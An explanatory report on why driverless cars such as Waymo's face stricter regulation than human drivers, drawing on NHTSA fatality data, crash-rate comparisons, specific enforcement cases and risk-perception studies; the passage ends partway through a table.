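# Why familiar, scattered harms and new, conspicuous harms are regulated unequally

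## Two kinds of harm and what unequal treatment means

Governments often regulate a new hazard more strictly than an old one that kills as many people or more. Nuclear power and air travel are long-standing examples. A recent one is the driverless car, which drives itself with no human responsible for watching the road.

Ordinary road deaths are one side of that comparison. In 2024, 39,254 people died on American roads, according to the yearly count by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026). That is about 107 deaths a day, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles traveled. For 2025, NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives a statistical projection of 36,640 deaths, about 100 a day and 1.10 per 100 million miles. The agency expects to revise that figure slightly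 in early 2027. NHTSA's newest figures, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, are 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02 per 100 million miles for January to June 2026. Because the rate has been higher in the second half of every year since at least 2014, the 1.02 is best compared with the 1.05 for the same months of 2025.

The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, counted 42,789 traffic deaths in 2024, more than NHTSA did, because it includes people who die up to a year after a crash. NHTSA includes only deaths within 30 days of a crash on a public road. The death rate has fallen considerably since 1975, when it was 3.35 per 100 million miles driven, but Americans now drive so much more that the yearly total has dropped by only about 12 percent.

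Two examples of the new, conspicuous kind involve Waymo, which runs robotaxis (driverless cars that carry paying passengers) in several US cities. *Driverless Cars and Human Error* (Defant, 2026) describes a recall of 3,871 Waymo cars after some of them drove into closed freeway construction zones in 13 incidents, none of which caused a crash or an injury. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025 that left a number of Waymos stopped at dark intersections with their hazard lights on. Nobody was hurt, but a city supervisor called for a hearing. Defant and Slotkin both defend the technology, and Slotkin's figure of about 115 deaths on an average day in crashes with human drivers is somewhat higher than NHTSA's.

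### Three contrasts in one example

Human drivers and driverless cars differ in at least three ways that bear on how people and governments respond to the harm they cause. The harm may be diffuse or concentrated, and routine or novel, and either a human or a machine may be in control. An explanation that fits one of these differences may not explain the other two, so it helps to separate them before looking for causes.

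Diffuse harm is spread across many separate events, places and responsible parties. Road deaths are a clear example. The 39,254 deaths in 2024 came from 36,297 fatal crashes, or 1.08 deaths per crash, and those crashes involved 55,620 drivers. By NHTSA's estimate, each month of 2025 had between 2,400 and about 3,500 deaths, and every state had some.

Concentrated harm, the opposite of scattered harm, takes three forms. It can happen in one event, such as an airliner crash. It can fall on one known victim, such as a miner known to be trapped underground. Or it can come from one responsible party, as when one manufacturer's faulty part kills people in different towns over several years. These forms often occur separately. The faulty part, for example, kills its victims one by one, and nobody knows in advance who the next will be. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner,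 2026) compares the road deaths of 2023 to a full regional airplane crashing nearly every day. That comparison changes only the number of events, not the number of deaths or how well the victims are known in advance.

Of the three senses, "one event" mostly does not fit a robotaxi. A robotaxi is an ordinary passenger car with a few seats, driving on the same streets as everyone else, and there is no obvious reason why a fatal crash in one should cause more than the usual 1.08 deaths. The serious crashes that companies report look like other crashes. For example, The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report that Waymo sent to NHTSA about a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in June 2026. According to the report, a speeding SUV ran into a Waymo that was waiting at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to the hospital with serious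 injuries.

However, all the cars in a fleet run the same software and may rely on the same support staff, so they can fail together. That is roughly what happened in San Francisco. As Slotkin explains, the cars were designed to treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop and sometimes to ask a remote team for confirmation, and the requests came in faster than the team could answer them, which caused a traffic jam. A fault that made many cars dangerous at once would concentrate the harm in one event. Regulators may reasonably have that possibility in mind, but this risk is different from the deaths one would expect robotaxis to cause in normal driving.

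The idea of a single known victim does not fit well either. When a Waymo struck a child near a school in Southern California in January 2026, reportedly causing minor injuries, nobody could have known the day before which child it would hit. The same is true of any pedestrian a human driver hits. News coverage may name the victim and show their face, but only after the harm has happened.

The remaining difference is whether one party is responsible. The fatal crashes of 2024 involved more than 55,000 drivers, nearly all of them strangers to one another, while a robotaxi company answers for every mile its fleet drives, even when it is not at fault. In Scottsdale, Waymo had to file the report even though its car was standing still. Human driving also has large responsible parties that a count of drivers leaves out, such as carmakers and highway departments, but they don't do the driving.

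A harm is routine if society has long experience of it, and novel if its source is new. Conner estimates that more than four million people have died in American traffic crashes since the invention of the automobile, so road deaths are a clear example of a routine harm. Being hit by a robotaxi is physically the same as being hit by any other car, but the harm is novel because its source is new. Novelty wears off over time, as it did with cars.

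Whether a harm involves a human or a machine is a separate question from whether it is routine or novel, though driverless cars are both machines and new. Elevators have run without operators for generations, so a death in one involves a machine but is still routine. When electric scooters first appeared on city sidewalks, they were a new source of harm with a human in control. Some cases fall between human and machine. With driver assistance, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), software steers and brakes while a human remains responsible, and either or both can cause a crash.

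### Expected deaths, risk per mile and statistical lives

To say that two hazards are treated unequally, we need a measure by which they are equal. The usual one is expected deaths, the average number of deaths a risk causes. This is the probability of each possible accident multiplied by the number of people it would kill, added up over all the possible accidents. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000 people amounts to 10 expected deaths a year, the same as a hazard that reliably kills 10 people a year in 10 separate accidents. The rare accident kills nobody in most years. The measure is designed to ignore that difference, and whether it should is one of the points in dispute.

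Totals are no use when one activity is far more common than the other. Americans drove 3.29 trillion miles in 2024. Slotkin gives Waymo's total, over the company's history up to mid-2026, as more than 220 million miles, which is what American drivers cover in about 35 minutes. Any sensible comparison therefore has to use risk per mile. At the national rate for 2025, 220 million miles of driving would bring about 2.4 deaths:

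$$220 \text{ million miles} \times \frac{1.10 \text{ deaths}}{100 \text{ million miles}} \approx 2.4 \text{ deaths}$$

Numbers this small carry little information. If deaths occur independently, a fleet with the national average death rate would have about a one in eleven chance of driving 220 million miles without a death. Injuries and less serious crashes are more frequent, so comparisons based on them become reliable after fewer miles.

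The human fatality rate also depends on what one counts. NHTSA's rate divides all deaths by all miles, so a death in a two-car crash is counted once against the miles of both cars. Anyone who instead counts every fatal crash a robotaxi is involved in, whoever caused it, should count human drivers the same way. In 2024, 55,620 drivers were involved in fatal crashes, or 1.69 per 100 million miles, about 40 percent above the familiar rate of 1.19. The national rate also includes rural highways at night, motorcycles and drunk drivers. A fair comparison needs a human benchmark, meaning the crash or error rate of people doing the same task in the same conditions.

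The number of people who will die on American roads in a given year is fairly easy to predict, but nobody can name them in advance. Economists call each such expected death in a group a statistical life, and US agencies put a money value on it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Economic Values Used in Analyses*, all of the department's proposed and final rules need an economic analysis, and some of these analyses use the value of a statistical life. The current figure, from the department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), is $14.2 million for analyses in 2025 prices. It was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen since with prices and real incomes.

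The number comes from small risks spread over many people. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already weigh safety against other things when they choose jobs and buy products. Suppose workers will accept an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of dying for $142 more in pay. A hundred thousand such workers receive $14.2 million in total, and on average one of them dies from the added risk. In a memo, the U.S. Coast Guard does the same calculation with an older value, $132 for the same risk and so $13.2 million, and warns that this is not what a specific human life is worth. It also tells its economists not to treat such figures as the sole test of whether a regulation is justified, since some statutes require or forbid a rule regardless of the result.

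A rule on automatic emergency braking shows how the value is used. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that NHTSA expected its requirement for such brakes on new cars and light trucks to prevent 362 deaths and 24,000 injuries once fully in effect. (In November 2026 the agency pushed the deadline back by two years.) Preventing the deaths alone is worth 362 × $14.2 million, or about $5.1 billion. If the rule cost carmakers and buyers less than that, its benefits would exceed its costs even without counting the injuries. Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) cites a 2023 NHTSA study that put the cost of US crashes to society at $340 billion, or $1.37 trillion with lost quality of life included.

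The method normally gives every death the same value, regardless of who dies or how. The Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household goods, made an exception in 2024, when it adopted guidance to count the life of anyone under 18 at twice the adult value. According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the commission withdrew that guidance in February 2026 and went back to one value for all ages.

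### What counts as unequal treatment

Regulators can treat two hazards differently in at least four respects, and strictness in one does not guarantee strictness in the others.

The most visible form of unequal treatment is the standard for permission, or how safe something must be before anyone may use it. Conner's essay proposes a rule from the advocacy group Families for Safe Streets that would require driverless cars to be ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than human drivers in any condition they operate in. The rule is only a proposal, but it shows that the level of safety required can differ between kinds of driver.

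Rules can also differ in who must prove safety. Conner contrasts aviation, where an independent body must certify a system before it carries passengers, with the American car industry, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and recalls follow if a problem is found. Two products could face the same written standard and still fare very differently, because only one needs approval before it goes on sale.

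The response to a single incident can also differ. It may be an investigation, a recall, a suspended permit, or nothing beyond a police report. The severity of these responses is hard to compare. A recall of 3,871 cars for a software fault may need only an update, which is a much smaller burden than taking the cars off the road.

The last measure is the cost per life saved, which is a rule's cost divided by the number of deaths it prevents. If the braking rule cost $3.62 billion, it would save lives at $10 million each, below the department's $14.2 million. If it cost ten times as much, the figure would be $100 million. When one agency adopts a rule that costs $100 million per life saved and another rejects one that costs $10 million, the same money could have saved more people.

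A difference in how two hazards are treated counts as an inequality worth explaining when the hazards cause equal expected deaths for the same amount of activity, their treatment differs in at least one of the four respects, and there is no other relevant difference between them. The case is even stronger when the more strictly treated hazard causes fewer expected deaths than the other. In this report, "the asymmetry" means stricter treatment of novel, concentrated harms than of routine, diffuse ones that cause as many or more expected deaths.

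Suppose two fleets each drive a billion miles in a year, with 11 expected deaths each. One consists of 100,000 private cars with human drivers, and the other belongs to a single robotaxi company. After one death, a regulator grounds the company's whole fleet and leaves the private cars alone. The first two conditions clearly hold, but the third is open to dispute. The company can perhaps correct a fault in every car at once, which no one can do with 100,000 drivers. The estimate of 11 deaths is also based on trillions of miles of past driving for the private cars, but on a much shorter record for the robotaxis.

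## How regulators treat human drivers and driverless cars

In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, the national association of state highway safety offices, complains that Americans have expected driverless cars to be flawless while quietly accepting the record of human drivers. He is right that people and driverless fleets face different demands before they may drive, when they crash and after someone dies. But the asymmetry also depends on driverless cars causing no more expected deaths per mile than people do. The evidence that they are at least as safe is strong for injuries but thin for deaths.

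### Permission to drive

In California, an adult who wants a driver's license has to pass a vision check, a written test and a road test of about 20 minutes. The state does not require statistical evidence that the applicant is unlikely to hurt anyone. It also licenses 16-year-olds, although teenagers crash far more often per mile than middle-aged drivers do. A license lasts for years, and most people renew it without taking another road test.

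When a driver kills someone, the police investigate that driver and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. A conviction generally requires proof of at least negligence. A driver who was sober, stayed at the scene and broke no traffic law usually keeps their license, and the state does not take other drivers off the road in response.

A company needs separate permits from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test driverless cars with a safety driver, test them without one and deploy them to the public. To charge for rides, it also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission. Law often screens new products in advance like this and judges familiar activities afterward, for reasons largely unrelated to cars. The DMV can suspend or restrict a permit if it finds the cars unsafe, without waiting for a court or an injury. One permit covers the whole fleet,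 so a suspension or restriction applies to every car at once.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to set safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. That is a higher bar than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. British courts already apply a standard with nearly the same wording to people, who commit careless driving if they fall below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. But drivers answer for falling short only after they have driven badly, while manufacturers have to satisfy the government beforehand.

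The British standard had little to govern in 2026. Under the government's June 2025 timetable, small pilot services could start from spring 2026, and the full act would take effect in the second half of 2027. The standard may also be hard to measure. Waymo already compares its software in simulation with a model of an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the danger, but Waymo has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

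### Reporting a crash

Human drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the unreported share at around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that American auto insurers fund.)

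Companies with driverless cars have had to report far more than human drivers. Since 2014, California has required companies testing these cars to report any crash that causes damage, however minor. In 2021, NHTSA added a nationwide rule, the Standing General Order, which requires reports of crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. At first, almost any physical contact counted, and one company reported a car that had scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the thresholds to roughly those for police reports.

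Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, measured how much more the companies had been reporting than human drivers would. They took every federal report from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, incidents on private property, cars under manual control and events that weren't crashes, which left 736. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, disregarding the car's expensive sensors and company branding. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22 percent.

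Besides recording crashes, the rule is meant to help NHTSA find defects. When a Waymo struck the child near a school in January 2026, the company notified the agency the same day and filed its formal report five days later. The agency then opened an investigation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate, also opened one. A human driver who caused the same minor injuries would probably have dealt only with the local police.

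The reporting rules are too lenient in one respect: they don't require companies to report how many miles their cars drive, and nobody can calculate a crash rate without mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and it was the only company for which Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate.

### Tempe, San Francisco and the California freeways

In March 2018, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing of self-driving cars eight days after one of them killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe at night. Uber stopped its tests in other places as well. The company employed an operator to watch the road, so the car was not fully driverless. Federal investigators found that the operator had been looking at a phone, and that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did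 not charge Uber, but they charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. About 17 pedestrians a day died on American roads in 2018, and governors do not ordinarily step in after such a death.

California's DMV suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, in October 2023, three weeks after one of its cars dragged a woman in San Francisco. A human driver had hit the woman, thrown her into the Cruise car's path and fled. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), the Cruise car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it, and it dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV acted partly because of the dragging, but it also accused Cruise of misrepresenting the incident by not showing it the video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide and later admitted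 to giving federal investigators a false report. A human driver who misled investigators could also face consequences, so the case is weaker evidence of unequal treatment than the outcome alone would suggest.

The November 2026 order against Waymo is a better test because its stated grounds include neither injury nor concealment. According to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5. The next day, a Waymo on Highway 280 in San Francisco tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic, and a video of it spread widely. The DMV then barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones with construction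 workers and equipment. Waymo said the Route 101 incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

The DMV's statement described the problem as "recurring." According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), the department had already dealt with similar incidents on May 18, which led to restrictions and corrective action. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars for the same fault. By November, the cars were back on the freeways and driving into work zones again.

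Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where the order did not apply. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, notes that the California halt was the company's second there over safety in 2026. To resume freeway rides in California, Waymo must prove that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions, Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Until then, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

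The order looks fairly ordinary if we think of Waymo's software as a single driver who repeated a mistake after being corrected. A person who drove into a closed work zone would probably get a ticket, and one who kept doing it after a warning might lose their license for a time. The order looks severe mainly because the same software drives thousands of cars, most of which had not made the mistake.

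### Two deaths that led to no such order

Twenty days before the freeway order took effect, a Tesla killed a 71-year-old man who was crossing Interstate 80, another Bay Area freeway, on foot at about 2:35 in the morning (Barmann, 2026, *Elderly Man Killed By Tesla In Self-Driving Mode on I-80 In Vallejo*). The car hit him at 70 miles per hour, and its driver said that Full Self-Driving, a driver-assistance system, was on. Video from the car showed it braking and steering left before the impact. At least one other vehicle then struck the man, but only the Tesla driver stayed at the scene. The Highway Patrol did not cite the Tesla driver there, though prosecutors could still charge him if the investigation found him responsible.

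Tesla needed no driverless permit for that trip because the law treats the person behind the wheel as the driver, so the DMV had no such permit to suspend. NHTSA has been investigating Full Self-Driving since October 2025, after 58 reports of cars ignoring traffic signals, veering into oncoming traffic or turning from the wrong lane. Such an investigation can lead to a recall, but drivers can normally keep using the system in the meantime.

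The other death was in Dallas on the night of August 7, 2026. According to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026), a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. A human was driving the first car. The Standing General Order requires Waymo to report a fatal crash of this kind, whoever caused it. No known order has restricted Waymo after the Dallas death, or Tesla's software after the one in Vallejo.

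These two deaths apparently brought no stronger a response than three cars in a work zone, which suggests that regulators were not reacting mainly to the severity of the harm, or simply to the presence of a machine. The freeway case differed in that the authorities could trace a repeated fault to one company, and that company needed their permission to operate. This pattern also fits Tempe and San Francisco, though a handful of cases can't prove that it is general.

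### Injury crashes per mile

The largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas. They had about 180 crashes with an injury, 82 percent fewer than the roughly 1,020 expected from the human benchmark. They also had 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than the benchmark.

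Waymo's researchers build the benchmark from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the counties where the cars operate. They include only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, leaving out freeways. They then raise the human injury rate because they assume that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts tend to have more crashes per mile.

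For Waymo, the comparison includes every crash reported to NHTSA in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault. The two main exceptions are crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo and crashes into a legally parked Waymo. These are excluded because police data do not count human-driven vehicles in those situations either.

Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to about 74 percent. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco but only 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's own crash rates in the two cities are fairly similar, so the difference in benchmarks is the main reason it reports a 90 percent reduction in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles.

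Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo have published this method in peer-reviewed journals. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash data to human* covered the first 7.14 million miles and found 85 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covered 56.7 million miles and sorted the crashes into eleven types. In the newest data, Waymo's cars have 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48 percent fewer rear-end injury crashes, which now make up almost half of all their injury crashes.

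Insurance claims also suggest that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. In a peer-reviewed study led by the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) found that over 3.8 million miles, Waymo's cars had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers would have had, and no bodily injury claims.

Teoh and colleagues, who work for IIHS, not Waymo, reached a similar result using a different method. They compared the Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would have reported with the crashes that human drivers did report to the police in the same urban areas, again excluding freeways. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

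| Analysis | Driverless miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, to October 2023 | 7.14 million | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 | about 50 million | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The reductions are similar even though Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers is two and a half times the IIHS one. Waymo counts minor injuries that might never have been reported to the police and adds an estimate of unreported human crashes, while Teoh and colleagues leave out both. Because such different methods give almost the same ratio, together they are better evidence than either would be alone.

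Some caution is still warranted. Nearly half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, which lowers the number of people who can get hurt. Empty cars can't be the whole explanation, because their airbags deploy too, and Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag went off in any vehicle. The IIHS sample also had only three crashes with cyclists, so the true rate of these crashes could be anywhere from well below the human rate to more than three times as high. The results apply only to Waymo, and they compare it with how people actually drive, drunk drivers included, which is an easier standard to beat than a careful and competent driver.

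Crash rates like these do not account for fault. Understanding AI reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was hurt or an airbag deployed. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The January crash with the child was the only one in which a moving Waymo ran into another vehicle or a pedestrian and might plausibly share the blame.

### Why the mileage cannot settle the question of deaths

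Deaths are much rarer than injuries. At the national rate for 2024, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would bring about 3.2.

Suppose that nobody had died in a crash with a Waymo over that distance. We could still not conclude that the cars were much safer. When the expected number of deaths is 3.0, there is a 5 percent chance of seeing none, so the highest death rate that would be reasonably compatible with a perfect record is

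$$\frac{3.0 \text{ deaths}}{271.3 \text{ million miles}} \approx 1.1 \text{ deaths per } 100 \text{ million miles}$$

This 95 percent upper bound is barely below the national rate of 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. To show an 80 percent reduction in the same way, a fleet would have to drive about 1.26 billion miles without a death. Even a fleet that really was 80 percent safer would average about three deaths over that distance, so in practice it would need to drive much further.

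Waymo's record is not perfect. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a speeding SUV hit both from behind, causing a six-car pileup that killed one person. In September 2025, a motorcycle in Tempe hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a parking lot. According to Waymo's report to NHTSA, another car then struck the motorcyclist in the roadway and drove off. The man in Dallas was at least the third person to die, but Waymo's data end before his death and do not cover Dallas.

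Waymo's cars were in at least two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. The IIHS data allow a closer comparison with human drivers than the national death rate, which covers every kind of road and counts deaths rather than cars involved in fatal crashes. On non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, human drivers were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes.

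Two fatal crashes is well below the six expected at the human rate, but the difference could still be luck. If Waymo's true rate were the same as the human one, there would be about a 6 percent chance of two or fewer fatal crashes. Had there been a third, the corresponding chance, of three or fewer, would be about 15 percent. The comparison is also inexact because the IIHS figures come from 2021 to 2024 and cover whole urban areas, not only the districts where Waymo drives most.

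Waymo agrees that it lacks the mileage to test deaths separately, so it groups them with serious injuries. Its figures for the combined category imply about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Because fatal and serious-injury crashes have much the same causes, this is the best available evidence that the cars also cause fewer expected deaths, but it will remain indirect until they have driven more miles.

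### Hazards that crash rates miss

California's DMV restricted Waymo's service on freeways, where the fault had appeared, but not on city streets. The Associated Press, citing the company, reported that Waymo's cars kept running on city streets as normal. The limited restriction suggests that California was not simply holding machines to an impossible standard, since it would then have taken Waymo off the road altogether.

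Freeways are also where the evidence for Waymo's safety is weakest, because the company has driven few miles on them and publishes no freeway comparison with human drivers. The 82 percent figure covers only surface streets. Human drivers crash less per mile on freeways than in cities, so the benchmark there is harder to beat. A car that enters a closed lane at speed may also kill someone working on foot. We don't know whether Waymo's cars cause more or fewer expected deaths on freeways than human drivers do, so the best-known recent example of the asymmetry may not be a true example of it.

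Crash rates leave out warning signs such as a car driving into a work zone without hitting anyone. They also leave out some of the harm caused when a car stops in the wrong place. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Understanding AI reports that an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people complained of back pain. Under Waymo's counting rules, the crash does not appear in the company's comparison because nothing touched the Waymo.

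Driverless cars can also get in the way of emergency crews. *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), an unofficial copy of a Verge article hosted at thevergetoday.pages.dev, mentions a report that a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026. It adds that such delays rarely show up in the federal crash data. A patient who died because of such a delay would not count as a road death.

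Nordhoff (2023), in *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)*, analyzed 325 public comments to the Public Utilities Commission about paid driverless service in San Francisco. Some commenters objected to cars that stopped without warning or blocked emergency vehicles. Others objected to surveillance by the cars' cameras or to feeling like guinea pigs, which crash statistics don't measure. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample of the public, but some of the harms they describe are real. Human drivers also block ambulances, but they can see an officer signaling them to move.

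A whole fleet can also stop at once, as happened on a small scale during the San Francisco power cut. In a larger failure in April 2026, Apollo Go robotaxis stopped all over Wuhan, China, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers rarely cause harm concentrated in one event like this, and a fleet's past crash rate is of little use in predicting it.

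## Dread and unfamiliarity

One possible cause of the asymmetry is that some hazards frighten people more than others that kill as many, and governments respond to the fear. Psychologists have studied this idea since the 1970s. They linked people's sense of risk to two groups of traits, called dread risk and unknown risk, which are roughly how frightening and how unfamiliar a hazard is. The evidence is better for dread than for unfamiliarity, and neither explains very well why ordinary road deaths get so little response.

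### Starr's accident records

In 1969, the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to work out how much risk Americans would accept from a technology in return for its benefits. He assumed that society had reached a nearly optimal balance by trial and error, so he inferred what people accepted from the risks they already lived with rather than from a survey. He estimated the death rate and dollar benefit of several activities and plotted one against the other. He concluded that the public accepts risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones with the same benefit.

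The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks doesn't easily explain why driverless cars face stricter treatment. People choose to drive, but pedestrians don't choose to share the street with drunk drivers any more than with robotaxis, and Starr himself counted motor vehicles among the involuntary risks.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed Starr's data and found that his 1,000-fold figure was speculative. His curve for involuntary risks had only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Natural hazards have no benefit, so their position on the curve was arbitrary. Starr thought accepted risk rose with the cube of the benefit on both curves. When Otway and Cohen fitted the curves by computer, they got a power of 1.8 for voluntary risks and about 6 for involuntary ones. Curves with such different powers cross,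 so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured.

The individual points were also uncertain. Starr valued electric power at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national income would disappear without it. Otway and Cohen based their estimate on the utility industry's output and got about $100 at most. They did not doubt that choice and control affect which risks people accept. But accident records show only how many people died, not how large people thought the risk was or whether they were content with it.

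### Thirty hazards on nine scales

In 1978, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues surveyed 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands about 30 hazards, ranging from bicycles and food coloring to handguns and nuclear power.

Some participants rated the benefits of each hazard and others rated its risk of death. Both groups gave the item they rated lowest a 10 and scaled the rest against it, so a hazard that seemed five times as risky as the safest one got a 50. Everyone then judged whether each hazard's present risk was acceptable, and if not, how many times safer or riskier it should be.

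Finally, they rated every hazard from 1 to 7 on nine traits:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can prevent harm
- whether the risk is new or old
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
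- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

The average ratings form a table with 30 rows and nine columns, and many of the columns resemble one another. For example, hazards that people call voluntary also tend to get high ratings for control. Factor analysis is a way of replacing such overlapping columns with a few underlying scores. If each trait is rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, a model with two factors says that

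$$z_{ij} \approx a_j F_i + b_j G_i$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the rating of hazard $i$ on trait $j$, and $F_i$ and $G_i$ are the hazard's scores on the two factors. The loadings $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the trait's correlations with the first and second factors. A factor's share of the total variation is the average of its nine squared loadings. The first factor has the largest possible share, and the second explains as much as possible of the remaining variation.

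In 1978, the first factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation and the second for 21 percent, so two scores per hazard captured 80 percent of the variation in the nine traits. Researchers name factors according to the traits that load on them, and in later studies this group settled on "unknown risk" and "dread risk." The traits divided less clearly in 1978, when catastrophic potential and the feeling of dread loaded on both factors, and lack of control loaded on the unknown factor rather than the dread one.

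A factor analysis shows which traits go together, but not whether they make a hazard seem risky. In *Rating the Risks*, the same researchers compared risk ratings with technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 hazards. Experts' ratings followed these estimates closely, but laypeople's did so only moderately. Four variables predicted the ratings given by League members and students almost perfectly: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and the participants' own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

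Nuclear power was at or near the bad end of every scale. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that people do not dread diagnostic X-rays, which also expose them to radiation, and suggests that the difference may come from nuclear power's association with nuclear weapons.

But opponents of nuclear power also expected it to kill far more people than officials estimated. Almost 40 percent of respondents in *Rating the Risks* expected more than 10,000 deaths in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The main government study of the time estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year. Someone who expects 100,000 deaths may want strict rules because they disagree with the experts about how many people would die, even if they give dread no extra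 weight.

### The same ratings in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the 1978 study with few changes. They recruited 83 Americans online in August 2013 and kept 75 after removing those who had not read the instructions. The rank correlation between the old and new risk ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean that the 30 hazards were ranked in exactly the same order. That is a high correlation after 35 years and with a more varied group of people. The nine traits again reduced to two factors, though dread now accounted for 37 percent of the variation and unknown risk for 47 percent.

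| | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power | Commercial aviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (least risky hazard = 10) | 50 | 64 | 34 |
| Dread (7 = most dreaded) | 2.56 | 5.28 | 4.49 |
| Control (7 = most controllable) | 4.41 | 2.19 | 2.68 |
| Newness (1 = new, 7 = old) | 5.70 | 3.73 | 5.47 |
| Deaths at once (7 = large numbers) | 4.10 | 5.97 | 6.00 |
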